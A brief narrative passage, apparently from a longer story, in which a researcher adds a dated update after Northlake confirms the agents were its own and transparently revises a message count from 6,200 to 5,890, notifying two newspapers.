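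On day 9 Northlake confirms that the agents were its own. The researcher adds this as a dated update and leaves her original wording in place, so readers can see what the public evidence supported. On day 20 a librarian notices that 310 of the messages came from an ordinary spam program. The researcher changes the total to 5,890, explains the error next to the new figure, corrects the title, and writes to the two newspapers that had printed 6,200.
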